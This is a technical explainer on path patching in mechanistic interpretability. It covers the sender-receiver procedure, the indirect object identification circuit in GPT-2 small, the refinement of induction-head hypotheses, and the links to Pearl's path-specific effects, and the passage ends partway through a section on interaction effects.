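# Does Path Patching Isolate the Causal Paths a Circuit Hypothesis Claims?

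## How does path patching test a claim about causal paths?

Path patching is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. A researcher runs a network on one input, replaces the values along chosen routes with those from a second input, leaves the other routes unchanged, and measures how much the output changes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced the technique in a study of how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, predicts which of two names completes a sentence. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) generalised it to test claims about any set of routes.

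### The network as a graph

A claim about causal paths usually refers to a computational graph, in which each node is an operation in the network and each edge is a value that flows from one operation to the next. A path is one route through this graph, and a full path runs from an input to the output. One network has many valid graphs, since a researcher can draw a whole layer as a single node or split it into smaller pieces. A claim can refer only to parts that the chosen graph keeps separate.

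Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. Interpretability researchers, following Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it:

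stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention head outputs + MLP output

An attention head moves information between token positions. It computes a query at the position it writes to, and a key and a value at each position it can read from. The match between query and key determines how much the head attends to a position, and the value determines what it copies from there. An earlier component can therefore influence a head by changing its queries, keys or values. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream and converts it into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, and "9.9" means head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero.

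Layers only add to the residual stream, so a component's output stays available to every later component, and a signal can bypass any layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) illustrates this with a simplified transformer that has only two attention layers. Its computation expands into a sum over four paths: from the input straight to the logits, through the first layer alone, through the second alone, and through both in turn.

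A circuit is a part of the graph that produces some behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as a subgraph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry information between them. A circuit hypothesis is the claim that a particular subgraph carries out a particular behaviour on a stated set of inputs. This includes claims about the edges as well as the nodes, and the edges are hard to check with tools simpler than path patching.

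### What activation patching leaves open

Activation patching is a simpler tool than path patching. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs the Colosseum prompt again, overwrites one component's output with the saved Louvre value, and checks how the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" shift. The Colosseum prompt is the reference input, on which the researcher wants to explain the model's behaviour, and the Louvre prompt is the counterfactual input. The two prompts share grammar and subject matter, so a shift in the logits suggests that the overwritten component handles the identity of the landmark.

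The overwrite affects everything downstream, so the experiment measures the component's influence by all routes together. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of that influence can also depend on what the other components are doing.

Suppose a network contains components A and B and an output C. A might affect C only through B, which reads A's output and relays it. Alternatively, A might write to C directly, while B also reads A and boosts or dampens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that activation patching cannot distinguish these arrangements, because replacing either A or B changes the output in both cases. The results therefore fit a circuit diagram with or without an arrow from A to C.

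A researcher can determine whether A affects the output only through B by changing A while holding B at its reference value. The output changes if A also writes to C directly, and otherwise stays the same. Isolating the path through B is harder because the direct connection from A to C is the residual stream carrying A's output forward, with no component in between that the researcher could hold fixed.

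### The sender-receiver procedure

To isolate a route, Wang and colleagues calculated what a downstream component would have received if only that route had changed, then gave it that value. The upstream component, which they called the sender, is always an attention head in their work. The downstream component, or receiver, is either the query, key or value input of one or more later heads, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits.

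Their reference inputs are unfinished sentences about two people. In one of them Mary and John have gone to a shop, and the text breaks off just after "John gave a drink to", so the right continuation is "Mary". Each counterfactual input comes from the same template with three unrelated random names, so the grammar survives and the information that picks out Mary disappears. The procedure takes four runs of the model:

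1. Run the counterfactual input and save every activation.
2. Run the reference input and save every activation.
3. Run the reference input again with all attention heads frozen at their saved reference outputs, except the sender, which gets its saved counterfactual output. The MLPs and the layer norms (operations that rescale the stream) compute afresh from whatever reaches them. Record the input that arrives at the receiver.
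4. Run the reference input once more with nothing frozen, and overwrite the receiver's input with the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver compute normally and read off the result.

The result is a logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Wang and colleagues compared it with the unpatched model's logit difference and averaged the change over more than 200 pairs of inputs. A large drop means the connection from sender to receiver carried information the model was using.

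In the fourth run, the sender is back at its reference output. Its counterfactual output is present only in the third run, where the frozen heads keep it from spreading, and only the receiver's recorded input carries over to the fourth. If there are several receivers, the fourth run overwrites all their inputs at once, and each input keeps its recorded value even if the output of a receiver upstream has changed.

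Path patching measures the combined effect of a family of full paths rather than the effect of a single arrow. Upstream of the sender, the family includes every route, because the sender's new output reflects all the routes by which the counterfactual input reached it. Between sender and receiver, it includes the plain residual connection and every route through one or more MLPs, but excludes any route through another attention head. For example, if head 9.9 is the sender and the final residual stream is the receiver, a signal can pass through or around each of the MLPs in layers 9, 10 and 11. This makes 2³ = 8 routes, and the procedure patches them all together. Downstream of the receiver, the family again includes every route. If the receiver is the query of some head, that head's altered output affects later heads and MLPs, so the measurement combines the strength of the connection with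 its effects on the rest of the network. If the receiver is the final residual stream, only the last layer norm and the conversion to logits follow, and Wang and colleagues speak of a head's direct effect on the logits only in this case.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), which presents a method for altering one complete path at a time, objects that path patching usually changes a set of paths that share certain edges, and so shows the flow of information less precisely. Wang and colleagues grouped paths deliberately because they wanted to understand attention heads. They did not intervene on MLPs, which they treated as part of the connections between heads. As a result, if an MLP does essential processing between two heads, the procedure attributes that processing to the connection between them.

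To trace a whole circuit, they worked backwards from the logits. They first tested every head as a sender with the logits as receiver. They then made the inputs of the heads with large effects the new receivers and repeated the search upstream, eventually finding a circuit of 26 heads. Researchers still work this way. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) reports a search in five such stages, each of which scored all 672 heads of a model as senders over 100 prompts. It patches a receiver's value input to test whether the receiver reads what the sender wrote, and its query input to test whether the sender affects where the receiver attends.

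The main practical drawback is the amount of computation required. The first two runs can be reused for every test, but the later ones have to be repeated for each candidate sender and each new set of receivers. *APP* (2025) describes a shortcut that first prunes heads irrelevant to the task, which shrinks the search by 56% on average, and then applies ordinary path patching to the rest. Barez and colleagues survey other successors that automate the search edge by edge (ACDC) or replace the repeated runs with an estimate from gradients (edge attribution patching). The gradient estimate needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all edges, but its linear approximation can miss nonlinear effects.

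### From one connection to a whole hypothesis

Finding a large effect along a connection supports the claim that the connection matters. A circuit hypothesis also implies that the rest of the network matters little or not at all. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues test this by feeding the counterfactual input into every path outside the hypothesis, keeping the reference input on the paths within it, and checking whether the output stays the same. An unchanged output supports the hypothesis, whereas Wang and colleagues were looking for a change.

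In path patching, a hypothesis has four components: a computational graph, a measure δ of dissimilarity between outputs, a set P of important paths, and a distribution D of input pairs. δ might be the absolute difference between two numbers or the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions. Each input pair consists of a reference input r and a counterfactual input c, which can be another random example, an edited version of r, or an average over the dataset.

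The distribution is part of the hypothesis because it determines what the important paths have to explain. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", which the model usually completes with another number. When they corrupted the input to head 5.6 with random noise, the probability of a numerical completion fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. When they instead used a prompt with a different number as the counterfactual, the probability was 88.0%. They suspect that the head helps to recognise that the preceding token is a number. If so, the head belongs in a hypothesis about how the model recognises numbers, but not in one about how it uses their size.

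In an ordinary graph, every later node that reads a node's output gets the same value. Testing a hypothesis about paths may require the counterfactual value on one outgoing route and the reference value on another. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore rewrite the graph. Wherever several later nodes read the output of a subtree (a node together with everything that feeds into it), they make a separate copy of the subtree for each reader, and they repeat this until nothing is shared. Each full path then begins at its own copy of the input, and they can set each copy to r or c independently. The rewritten network gives the same output as the original as long as all copies hold the same input.

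Their running example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and connections that skip each of them:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times in this formula, once for each full path. Giving every occurrence its own label yields the rewritten network:

G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Here x₀ goes straight to the output, x₁ goes through only f₀, x₂ goes through only f₁, and x₃ goes through f₀ and then f₁.

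Let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = z², with reference input 1 and counterfactual input 0. The network outputs (2 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 12 on the reference input and 0 on the counterfactual input. Suppose the hypothesis is that every path is important except the one through f₀ and then f₁. To test it, we set x₃ to 0 and leave the other copies at 1. The output becomes (0 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 4. If the hypothesis were correct, the output would have stayed at 12, so an effect of 8 is unexplained.

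The sender-receiver procedure gives the same answer. With f₀ as sender and the input of f₁ as receiver, the recorded value is 0 + 1 = 1, and the last run outputs 1² + 2 + 1 = 4. Activation patching on f₀ would replace its output on both the route through f₁ and the route around it, lowering the network's output to (0 + 1)² + 0 + 1 = 2. That fall of 10 combines the effects of the two routes. The path-patching effect of 8 also depends on the skip connection into f₁ still carrying the reference input. Because f₁ squares a sum, a different value there would give a different effect.

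### Scoring a hypothesis

Write G_H(r, c) for the output when the important paths receive r and all others receive c. The average unexplained effect, or AUE, of a hypothesis H is the mean dissimilarity between this output and the original one over pairs drawn from D:

AUE(H) = E[δ(G(r), G_H(r, c))]

A hypothesis that held perfectly would have an AUE of zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered requiring zero dissimilarity on every pair, but found that this forced them to shrink the set of inputs drastically or to call nearly every component important. Averaging is less strict because the error can be large on a few inputs if it is small on the rest. For applications where rare failures matter, they suggest looking at the maximum instead.

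A raw AUE says little without a sense of scale. The natural yardstick is the average total effect, or ATE, which is the mean dissimilarity between G(r) and G(c), the outputs before and after switching the whole input. Dividing by it gives the proportion explained:

proportion explained = 1 − AUE(H) / ATE

The worked example has only one pair of inputs, with a total effect of 12 and an unexplained effect of 8, so the proportion explained is 1 − 8/12, or about 33%. A hypothesis under which every path is important scores 100% by definition, and one under which no path is important scores 0%.

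The proportion explained can be negative. For example, a network might add its input x to a second path that carries −0.9x. Switching the input from 1 to 0 moves the output from 0.1 to 0. Switching only the second path moves it from 0.1 to 1, nine times as far, so the hypothesis that only the second path is unimportant has a proportion explained of −800%. The score can also be misleadingly high when the output under study is the network's prediction loss and the network is usually right with high confidence. A counterfactual input then produces an enormous loss, so even a poor hypothesis recovers close to 100% of the gap. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest dividing by the loss of a uniform guess in such cases.

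Path patching gives all the unimportant paths the same counterfactual input. It could instead draw a separate input for each path, and causal scrubbing, a more general method from 2022, usually uses more distinct inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues defend the single input partly with an example in which three components compute the same function f and a later node averages their outputs. If all three receive the same counterfactual input c, the average is f(c), which the network could produce on a real input. Three different inputs would give an average that may never occur in normal operation, and later layers may react to it strangely. Sharing one input also lets paths that cancel each other count as unimportant together, even if each would matter alone.

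Using only two distinct inputs also keeps the computation manageable. The number of paths doubles with every block that a signal can either pass through or skip. Counting each attention layer and each MLP of GPT-2 small as one block gives 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million paths, before any division into heads or token positions. With two inputs, many copied subtrees hold identical values, so the software computes each value once and reuses it.

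### The path-specific effect

The quantity behind path patching comes from causal inference. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) discusses a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which may itself affect their recovery. One can find the drug's direct effect by holding aspirin intake constant, but there is no variable one can hold constant to switch off the direct effect and leave only the effect that runs through aspirin. The residual stream creates the same problem for isolating an indirect path through a transformer.

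Pearl deactivates paths instead of fixing variables. To measure the effect through aspirin, he withholds the drug and gives the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken on it. In general, he selects a set of edges. Within each equation of the causal model, quantities that arrive along selected edges respond to the change in the cause, and all the others keep the values they had before the change. Suppose X affects Z, both affect W, and Z and W together determine the outcome Y. To measure the effect along X → Z → W → Y, Pearl uses the new value of Z in the equation for W and the old value in the equation for Y. Z therefore has two values at once, which is what copying a subtree achieves in a neural network.

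Pearl's reference value corresponds to r, and his new value corresponds to c. The change from r to c travels along the paths he selects, so these are the paths a hypothesis calls unimportant. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe G_H(r, c) as exactly equal to the path-specific effect, which is slightly imprecise because Pearl defines the effect as a difference from the reference outcome. It therefore corresponds to G_H(r, c) − G(r), or 4 − 12 = −8 in the worked example.

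Some sets of paths cannot be specified by choosing edges. If two edges lead into a node and two lead out, keeping all four allows four paths through the node, but a hypothesis may include only two of them. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014) solves this problem in statistics with path interventions, which give a variable a new value along only one outgoing path. The fully copied graph lets researchers do the same in a neural network.

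Path-specific effects are hard to estimate in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Pearl notes that the effect along X → Z → W → Y cannot in general be recovered from data, even when the causal model has no hidden common causes. With a neural network, a researcher can run both inputs and inspect or replace every intermediate value. Path patching therefore computes the path-specific effect exactly for a given pair of inputs, and statistical uncertainty comes only from the choice of pairs to sample.

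## What did path patching show about indirect object identification and induction?

The first two path-patching studies examined small models. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, chooses between two names. In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues examined how a two-layer model repeats patterns from earlier in a text. Current models are much larger, but according to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, the name-choosing circuit is still the most common benchmark for methods that locate a behaviour inside a model.

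### The task

In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to complete a sentence with the name of the recipient. For example, a sentence might first mention that Mary and John went to a shop and then break off after "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. One way to solve the task is to list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

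The counterfactual sentences use three unrelated names, so the next word should still be a name, but no name occurs twice. Patching from them therefore reveals the components that help determine which name GPT-2 predicts, and mostly leaves out those that lead it to predict a name at all.

### Tracing the circuit back from the output

The backward search from the logits found these main groups:

| Receiver | Position of the senders | Heads with large effects | Label |
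|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | Final word, "to" | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name mover heads |
| Logits | Final word, "to" | 10.7, 11.10 | Negative name mover heads |
| Queries of the name movers | Final word, "to" | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition heads |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | Second "John" | 0.1, 3.0 | Duplicate token heads |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | Second "John" | 5.5, 6.9 | Induction heads |
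| Keys of the induction heads | Word after the first "John" | 2.2, 4.11 | Previous token heads |

Patching any of the first three heads lowered the logit difference sharply, so these heads push the model towards "Mary". Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so these two heads push the model away from the right answer on ordinary inputs. Wang and colleagues speculated that they make the model less confident, which helps it avoid a high loss when it is wrong.

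The table, read forwards, describes a mechanism in which heads in the early and middle layers detect that "John" has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads (S for "subject", here John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of the name movers. The name movers then attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy what they attend to.

The search did not cover every connection. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues tested only the queries, reasoning that the values just copy names and that the key for "Mary" forms too early in the sentence to hold much information about the task. For the S-inhibition heads, they tested all three inputs. The values had the largest effect, and the queries had no significant effect. Testing the keys identified three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention patterns were harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues added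 these to the circuit as "fuzzy" duplicate token and induction heads.

Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, repeated parts of this work with new software. They found that the same three heads favoured the right name most strongly and the same two opposed it most strongly. The effect of patching the connection from the S-inhibition heads varied between name movers. Patching it through the queries of 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the reference and counterfactual inputs, but patching it through the query of 9.6 raised the logit difference by 4.9%. The original experiment patched the queries of all three name movers together, which would conceal such an exception.

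### How the heads got their labels

Path patching showed which heads influence which inputs, and in which direction. The claims about what the heads do came mostly from other tests.

The main evidence for the name movers was their attention and copying. On average they gave "Mary" an attention probability of 0.59, and the more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit (the correlation was above 0.81). To check whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers passed the same test when the sign of their output was reversed.

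The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John". When Wang and colleagues patched all four heads' connections to the name movers' queries at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Here path patching did give evidence about function, because the researchers measured a change in attention as well as in the logits.

To find out what the S-inhibition heads transmit, they turned to activation patching. They replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the repeated name, its position or both were different. A simple formula approximated the results:

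logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

The position term is 1 if the heads carry the original information about where "John" first occurred, and −1 if they carry the reverse. The name term is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 if the two names are swapped. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. The heads therefore seem to pass information to the name movers mainly about which position to avoid, and secondarily about which name.

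Attention patterns also distinguished the two groups of heads further upstream. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first, while 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after the first "John", as induction heads do. All four behaved as expected on sequences of random tokens, outside the IOI task. Replacing their outputs with ones carrying altered position information lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

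The early part of the mechanism remains less certain than the end. Induction heads normally help predict the next token, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how these heads produce a position signal here. They also did not have time to check whether the weights of the duplicate token heads suit them to matching and locating repeated tokens.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages over three-name sentences from the same template. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though removing these heads should ruin the model's performance if they write the answer.

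Wang and colleagues then repeated the search for direct effects on the logits in the damaged model. Several heads that had contributed little were now the main contributors. The negative name movers did less harm, and 10.7 began to help. They selected eight heads whose effects exceeded 2% and called them backup name mover heads. Only four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers in the intact model. The others copy both names or attend mainly to "John".

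This result is consistent with the large effects that path patching found for the name movers. The search for direct effects kept later heads frozen, whereas a knockout lets them change in response. Path patching therefore measures what a head writes to the output in the intact model, which can differ greatly from what the model would lose without that head.

Two later studies found the same resilience. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' replication, knocking out the three name movers barely changed the logit difference, from 3.484 to 3.520. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues measured a loss of 0.28 from an original 2.57. Removing the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, which indicates that the heads substitute for one another. Beyond this task, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports partial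 compensation for missing heads across several model families, especially in later layers.

The cause of this compensation is disputed. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes part of the compensation to the negative heads, which suppress a name less once the name movers stop promoting it, and finds that the backup heads work differently. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups do not switch on when a signal is deleted. They weakened the signal in steps and measured how later heads responded. A true backup's response should stay flat until the signal falls below some level. Seven of the ten IOI heads they could test instead responded roughly linearly, and all seven already opposed the signal in the intact model.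 On this view, deleting the signal removes opposition that was always there. Vaidvanathan and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that the eight backup heads are not all of one kind.

### Validating the circuit

The circuit has 26 heads, including the backup heads. To test its faithfulness, Wang and colleagues knocked out every head outside it, as well as the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit does not use them. The average logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the original 3.56. They left all the MLPs in place. The MLPs also affect the logit difference, which fell to −1.1 when all of them except the first were knocked out.

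The backup heads had shown that a circuit can perform well and still omit parts that the model would fall back on. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test. Let M be the full model, C the circuit and K some set of heads in the circuit. If F is the average logit difference, then

incompleteness score = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A complete circuit should have a low score for every K, because removing the heads in K should affect the circuit and the model in the same way. There are too many sets to test them all. Randomly chosen sets gave low scores, and so did whole groups such as the name movers. But when Wang and colleagues built K one head at a time, always adding whichever of a few random candidates raised the score most, the score reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. The sets that produced these high scores mixed heads from different groups,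 for example 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9, and nobody could clearly interpret them.

A comparison with a simpler circuit also shows that the 87% figure establishes little on its own. The simpler circuit had only 13 heads, with no backup, negative or fuzzy ones. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, which made it more faithful than the 26-head circuit. Random and group knockouts showed that it was less complete, but the step-by-step search found similarly high incompleteness scores for both circuits.

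The proposed mechanism also led to a successful prediction. If GPT-2 relies on detecting repeated names, a second mention of Mary should make it more likely to answer "John". Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause raised the share of cases in which GPT-2 ranked "John" above "Mary" from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

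None of this tests the arrows in the circuit diagram together. The faithfulness score comes from knocking out heads, which leaves every connection among the remaining heads intact, whether or not the diagram includes it. For example, the name movers can still directly read the output of the induction heads at the second "John", although in the diagram that information reaches them through the S-inhibition heads. A diagram with the same heads at the same positions but different arrows would also score 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out this mismatch between defining a circuit by its edges and testing it by removing nodes. Path patching had tested arrows, but only for one group of receivers at a time. Variengien, a co-author of the IOI study, later used causal scrubbing to test the paths jointly and kept about 50%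 of the logit difference, with very large variation between examples.

### The textbook account of induction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues began with a set of paths and tested them all at once. Their subject was induction, the tendency of language models to continue a repeated pattern as it continued before. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan", because "athan" followed the earlier "N". The standard explanation, from Elhage and colleagues, involves two heads:

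1. At "athan", a previous token head in an early layer attends one position back and records in the residual stream that the preceding token was "N".
2. At the second "N", the query of an induction head in a later layer matches this record, so the head attends to "athan".
3. The induction head copies "athan" and raises its logit.

On this account, the induction head's query should depend only on the current token, its key only on the output of the previous-token head, and its value only on the token to be copied.

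The model had two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Attention patterns suggested that head 0.0 was a previous token head and that heads 1.5 and 1.6 were induction heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran the model on the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts, using other texts from the same collection as counterfactual inputs, and measured how much the prediction loss changed at each token. Paths that bypass the two induction heads always kept the reference input. A score of 0% therefore means a hypothesis does no better than treating every path through those two heads as unimportant, which changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token.

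### Refining the hypothesis

The number of paths depends on the length of the text. The paper's example is a song lyric in which "bad" is the token to be copied. For this lyric, the textbook account gives 15 paths. One runs straight from the current token to the query, and one runs straight from "bad" to the value. The other 13 run from "bad" and each earlier token through head 0.0 to the key. Tested separately, the claim about the value explained 64.1% of the effect, the claim about the query 48.7%, and the claim about the key 53.3%. All 15 paths together explained only 28.2%.

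The first refinement added paths through the other heads in the first layer. Several of these heads often attend to their own position. When they do, they output a transformed copy of the current token, which the induction heads could have learned to read as well as the original. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore added paths through all eight first-layer heads. For the query, these paths carried the current token, and for the value, they carried the token to be copied. For the key, the researchers let all eight heads carry the preceding token, but removed the paths from anything earlier. The score rose to 86.2% for the value and 72.6% for the query, but the key hardly improved, at 55.8%. The combined hypothesis explained 48.6%. Much of the initial failure thus arose because the induction heads used the expected tokens but received them along more paths than the textbook account allows.

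The weak result for the key suggested that earlier tokens mattered. Some first-layer heads, particularly 0.6, attend to several recent tokens, so the model might match longer patterns. When two or three tokens in a row match an earlier passage, that passage's continuation is more likely to repeat. The second refinement therefore let the query and key use a window of three tokens, the shortest that worked well. This raised the combined score to 55.2%.

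To find what was still missing, the researchers used path patching attribution, which shows where in a particular text a hypothesis fails. It keeps one reference text r, samples many counterfactual texts c, and computes for each token

E[L(G_H(r, c), y) − L(G(r), y)]

where y is the token that actually comes next and L is the prediction loss. The sign is kept, so a positive value means that the patched model predicts the token worse than the original. One of the texts mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the original model expects "Folk" by induction. The patched model is less capable of induction and so has a lower loss on "Jazz".

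The patched model did worse on words such as "Newport" itself when they had already appeared in the text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that head 1.5 has a second function, which they call parroting: it makes earlier tokens more likely to recur even when the preceding context does not match. In support of this, the head attends repeatedly to certain proper nouns, such as "Brazil", whatever the current token is. The hypothesis also performed much worse on uncommon tokens that had occurred before, with an average unexplained effect of 0.777 (about 46% explained), than on cases selected because induction helps, with 0.219 (about 76% explained). Each percentage is relative to that subset's own baseline.

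Parroting requires the key of head 1.5 to contain information about the token that might be repeated, not just the token before it. Adding the paths that supply this information, both directly and through the first-layer heads, brought the final score to 73.5%. The improvement shows that these paths matter, but the claim that head 1.5 uses them for parroting is an interpretation based on the attribution results and attention patterns.

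*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, an earlier study of a model with the same design, covered only tokens after which induction is especially useful. On those tokens, the textbook account recovered 35% of the loss and refined versions recovered 86% to 91%. This fits the idea that part of what the textbook account misses on ordinary text is not induction. The percentages are not directly comparable with those from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who counted every change in loss as an error. The earlier study compared average losses, so gains on some tokens could offset errors on others.

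## Does a measured effect belong to the patched path alone?

Path patching changes only the patched paths between the two runs, so any change in the output must come from them. In this sense, *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) is right to describe path patching as a procedure that "isolates the causal effect of the sender node". But in a nonlinear network, the size of the change usually also depends on what the other paths are carrying, so it can't be attributed to the patched paths alone.

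### One path, several effects

In the two-layer example, the rewritten network computes (2x₃ + x₂)² + 2x₁ + x₀. Switching x₃ from 1 to 0 lowers the output from 12 to 4, so the path through f₀ and then f₁ has a noising effect of 8. A researcher could instead start with the counterfactual input on every path, which gives an output of 0, and restore the reference input on this path only. This raises the output to 4, so the path's denoising effect is 4. The two effects differ even though both experiments alter the same path and use the same two inputs.

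The difference of 4 is the interaction effect. It comes from the middle term of the expanded square, 4x₃² + 4x₃x₂ + x₂². This term is nonzero only if both paths into f₁ carry the reference input, so noising either path removes it, while denoising only one path does not produce it.

One compromise is to average a path's effect over contexts, where a context specifies which of the other paths carry the reference input. With three other paths, there are eight contexts. Switching x₃ changes the output by 8 in the four contexts where x₂ is 1 and by 4 in the four where x₂ is 0, so the average is 6.

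| Path | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Average over contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Through f₀ only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Through f₁ only | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Through f₀, then f₁ | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Sum | 16 | 8 | 12 |

Switching the whole input has a total effect of 12. The noising effects add up to more than this because they include the shared term twice, and the denoising effects add up to less because they omit it.

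Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the same asymmetry with logic gates. In an AND gate, the output requires both A and B, so noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one restores nothing. In an OR gate, either A or B is enough, so noising only one has no effect, but denoising one restores the output. The interaction effect is positive for the AND gate and negative for the OR gate. An experimenter who only noises will miss A and B in the OR gate, and one who only denoises will miss them in the AND gate.

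### Paths that cancel

Two paths that don't interact can also each change the output when patched alone but leave it unchanged when patched together. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider a component f₀ that outputs roughly −x, alongside a skip connection that carries x, so the sum is always about zero. With a reference input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 0, patching the skip connection moves the output from 0 to −1, and patching the path through f₀ moves it from 0 to 1. Patching both leaves it at 0.

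Each path's effect here is independent of the other path's input. The two effects have opposite signs, but this doesn't show in the average unexplained effect when it measures absolute differences. The pair counts as unimportant only if both paths receive the same counterfactual input. For example, if the skip connection received 3 and f₀ received 5, the output would be −2.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reuse one counterfactual input partly because it takes less computation and gives more realistic internal values. They also want an unimportant component to remain unimportant when a researcher redraws it as several pieces that add up to it, since the network has not changed. Only a shared input guarantees this. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also think it reasonable to leave cancelling paths out of an explanation, because f₀ may have learned to erase information that is irrelevant or harmful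 on the inputs under study. The cancellation may fail on other inputs, so the claim of unimportance applies only to the tested distribution.

### What identification settles

In medicine and the social sciences, researchers first have to ask whether any experiment can determine a path-specific effect. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) uses the example of the HIV drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia then has to respond to AZT in its direct effect on survival, but behave as if there were no AZT in its effect on antibiotic use. Trials with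 and without AZT can't determine the result, because they don't show how these two states are related in the same patient. They can answer the corresponding question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkiller use.

Avin and colleagues turned this into a general condition. Experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect if the cause reaches some intermediate variable by an active path, and both an active and a blocked path lead from that variable to the outcome. If the model has no hidden common causes, experiments can identify the effect in every other case. The variable is called a recanting witness because, as *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains, it has to make one statement about the treatment on one path and retract it on another. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) finds that the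 obstacle remains in a graph with four paths, where two of the four effects cannot in general be estimated without stronger assumptions.

According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, the residual stream creates a recanting witness for every component of a transformer, since earlier values reach later layers both through the component and around it. Researchers can still compute the effect in a neural network because the functions linking the variables are known. However, the values that bypass the component can change the size of the effect.

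### Interactions in GPT-2 small

Vaidvanathan and colleagues worked out this dependence for activation patching. Write Y(a, b) for the output when the network runs on input a and one component is overwritten with its value on input b. Then

noising effect = Y(r, r) − Y(r, c)

denoising effect = Y(c, r) − Y(c, c)

interaction effect = Y(r, r) − Y(r, c) − Y(c, r) + Y(c, c)

so the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction effect. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the residual connection and the other heads in its layer, all of which write to the same sum.

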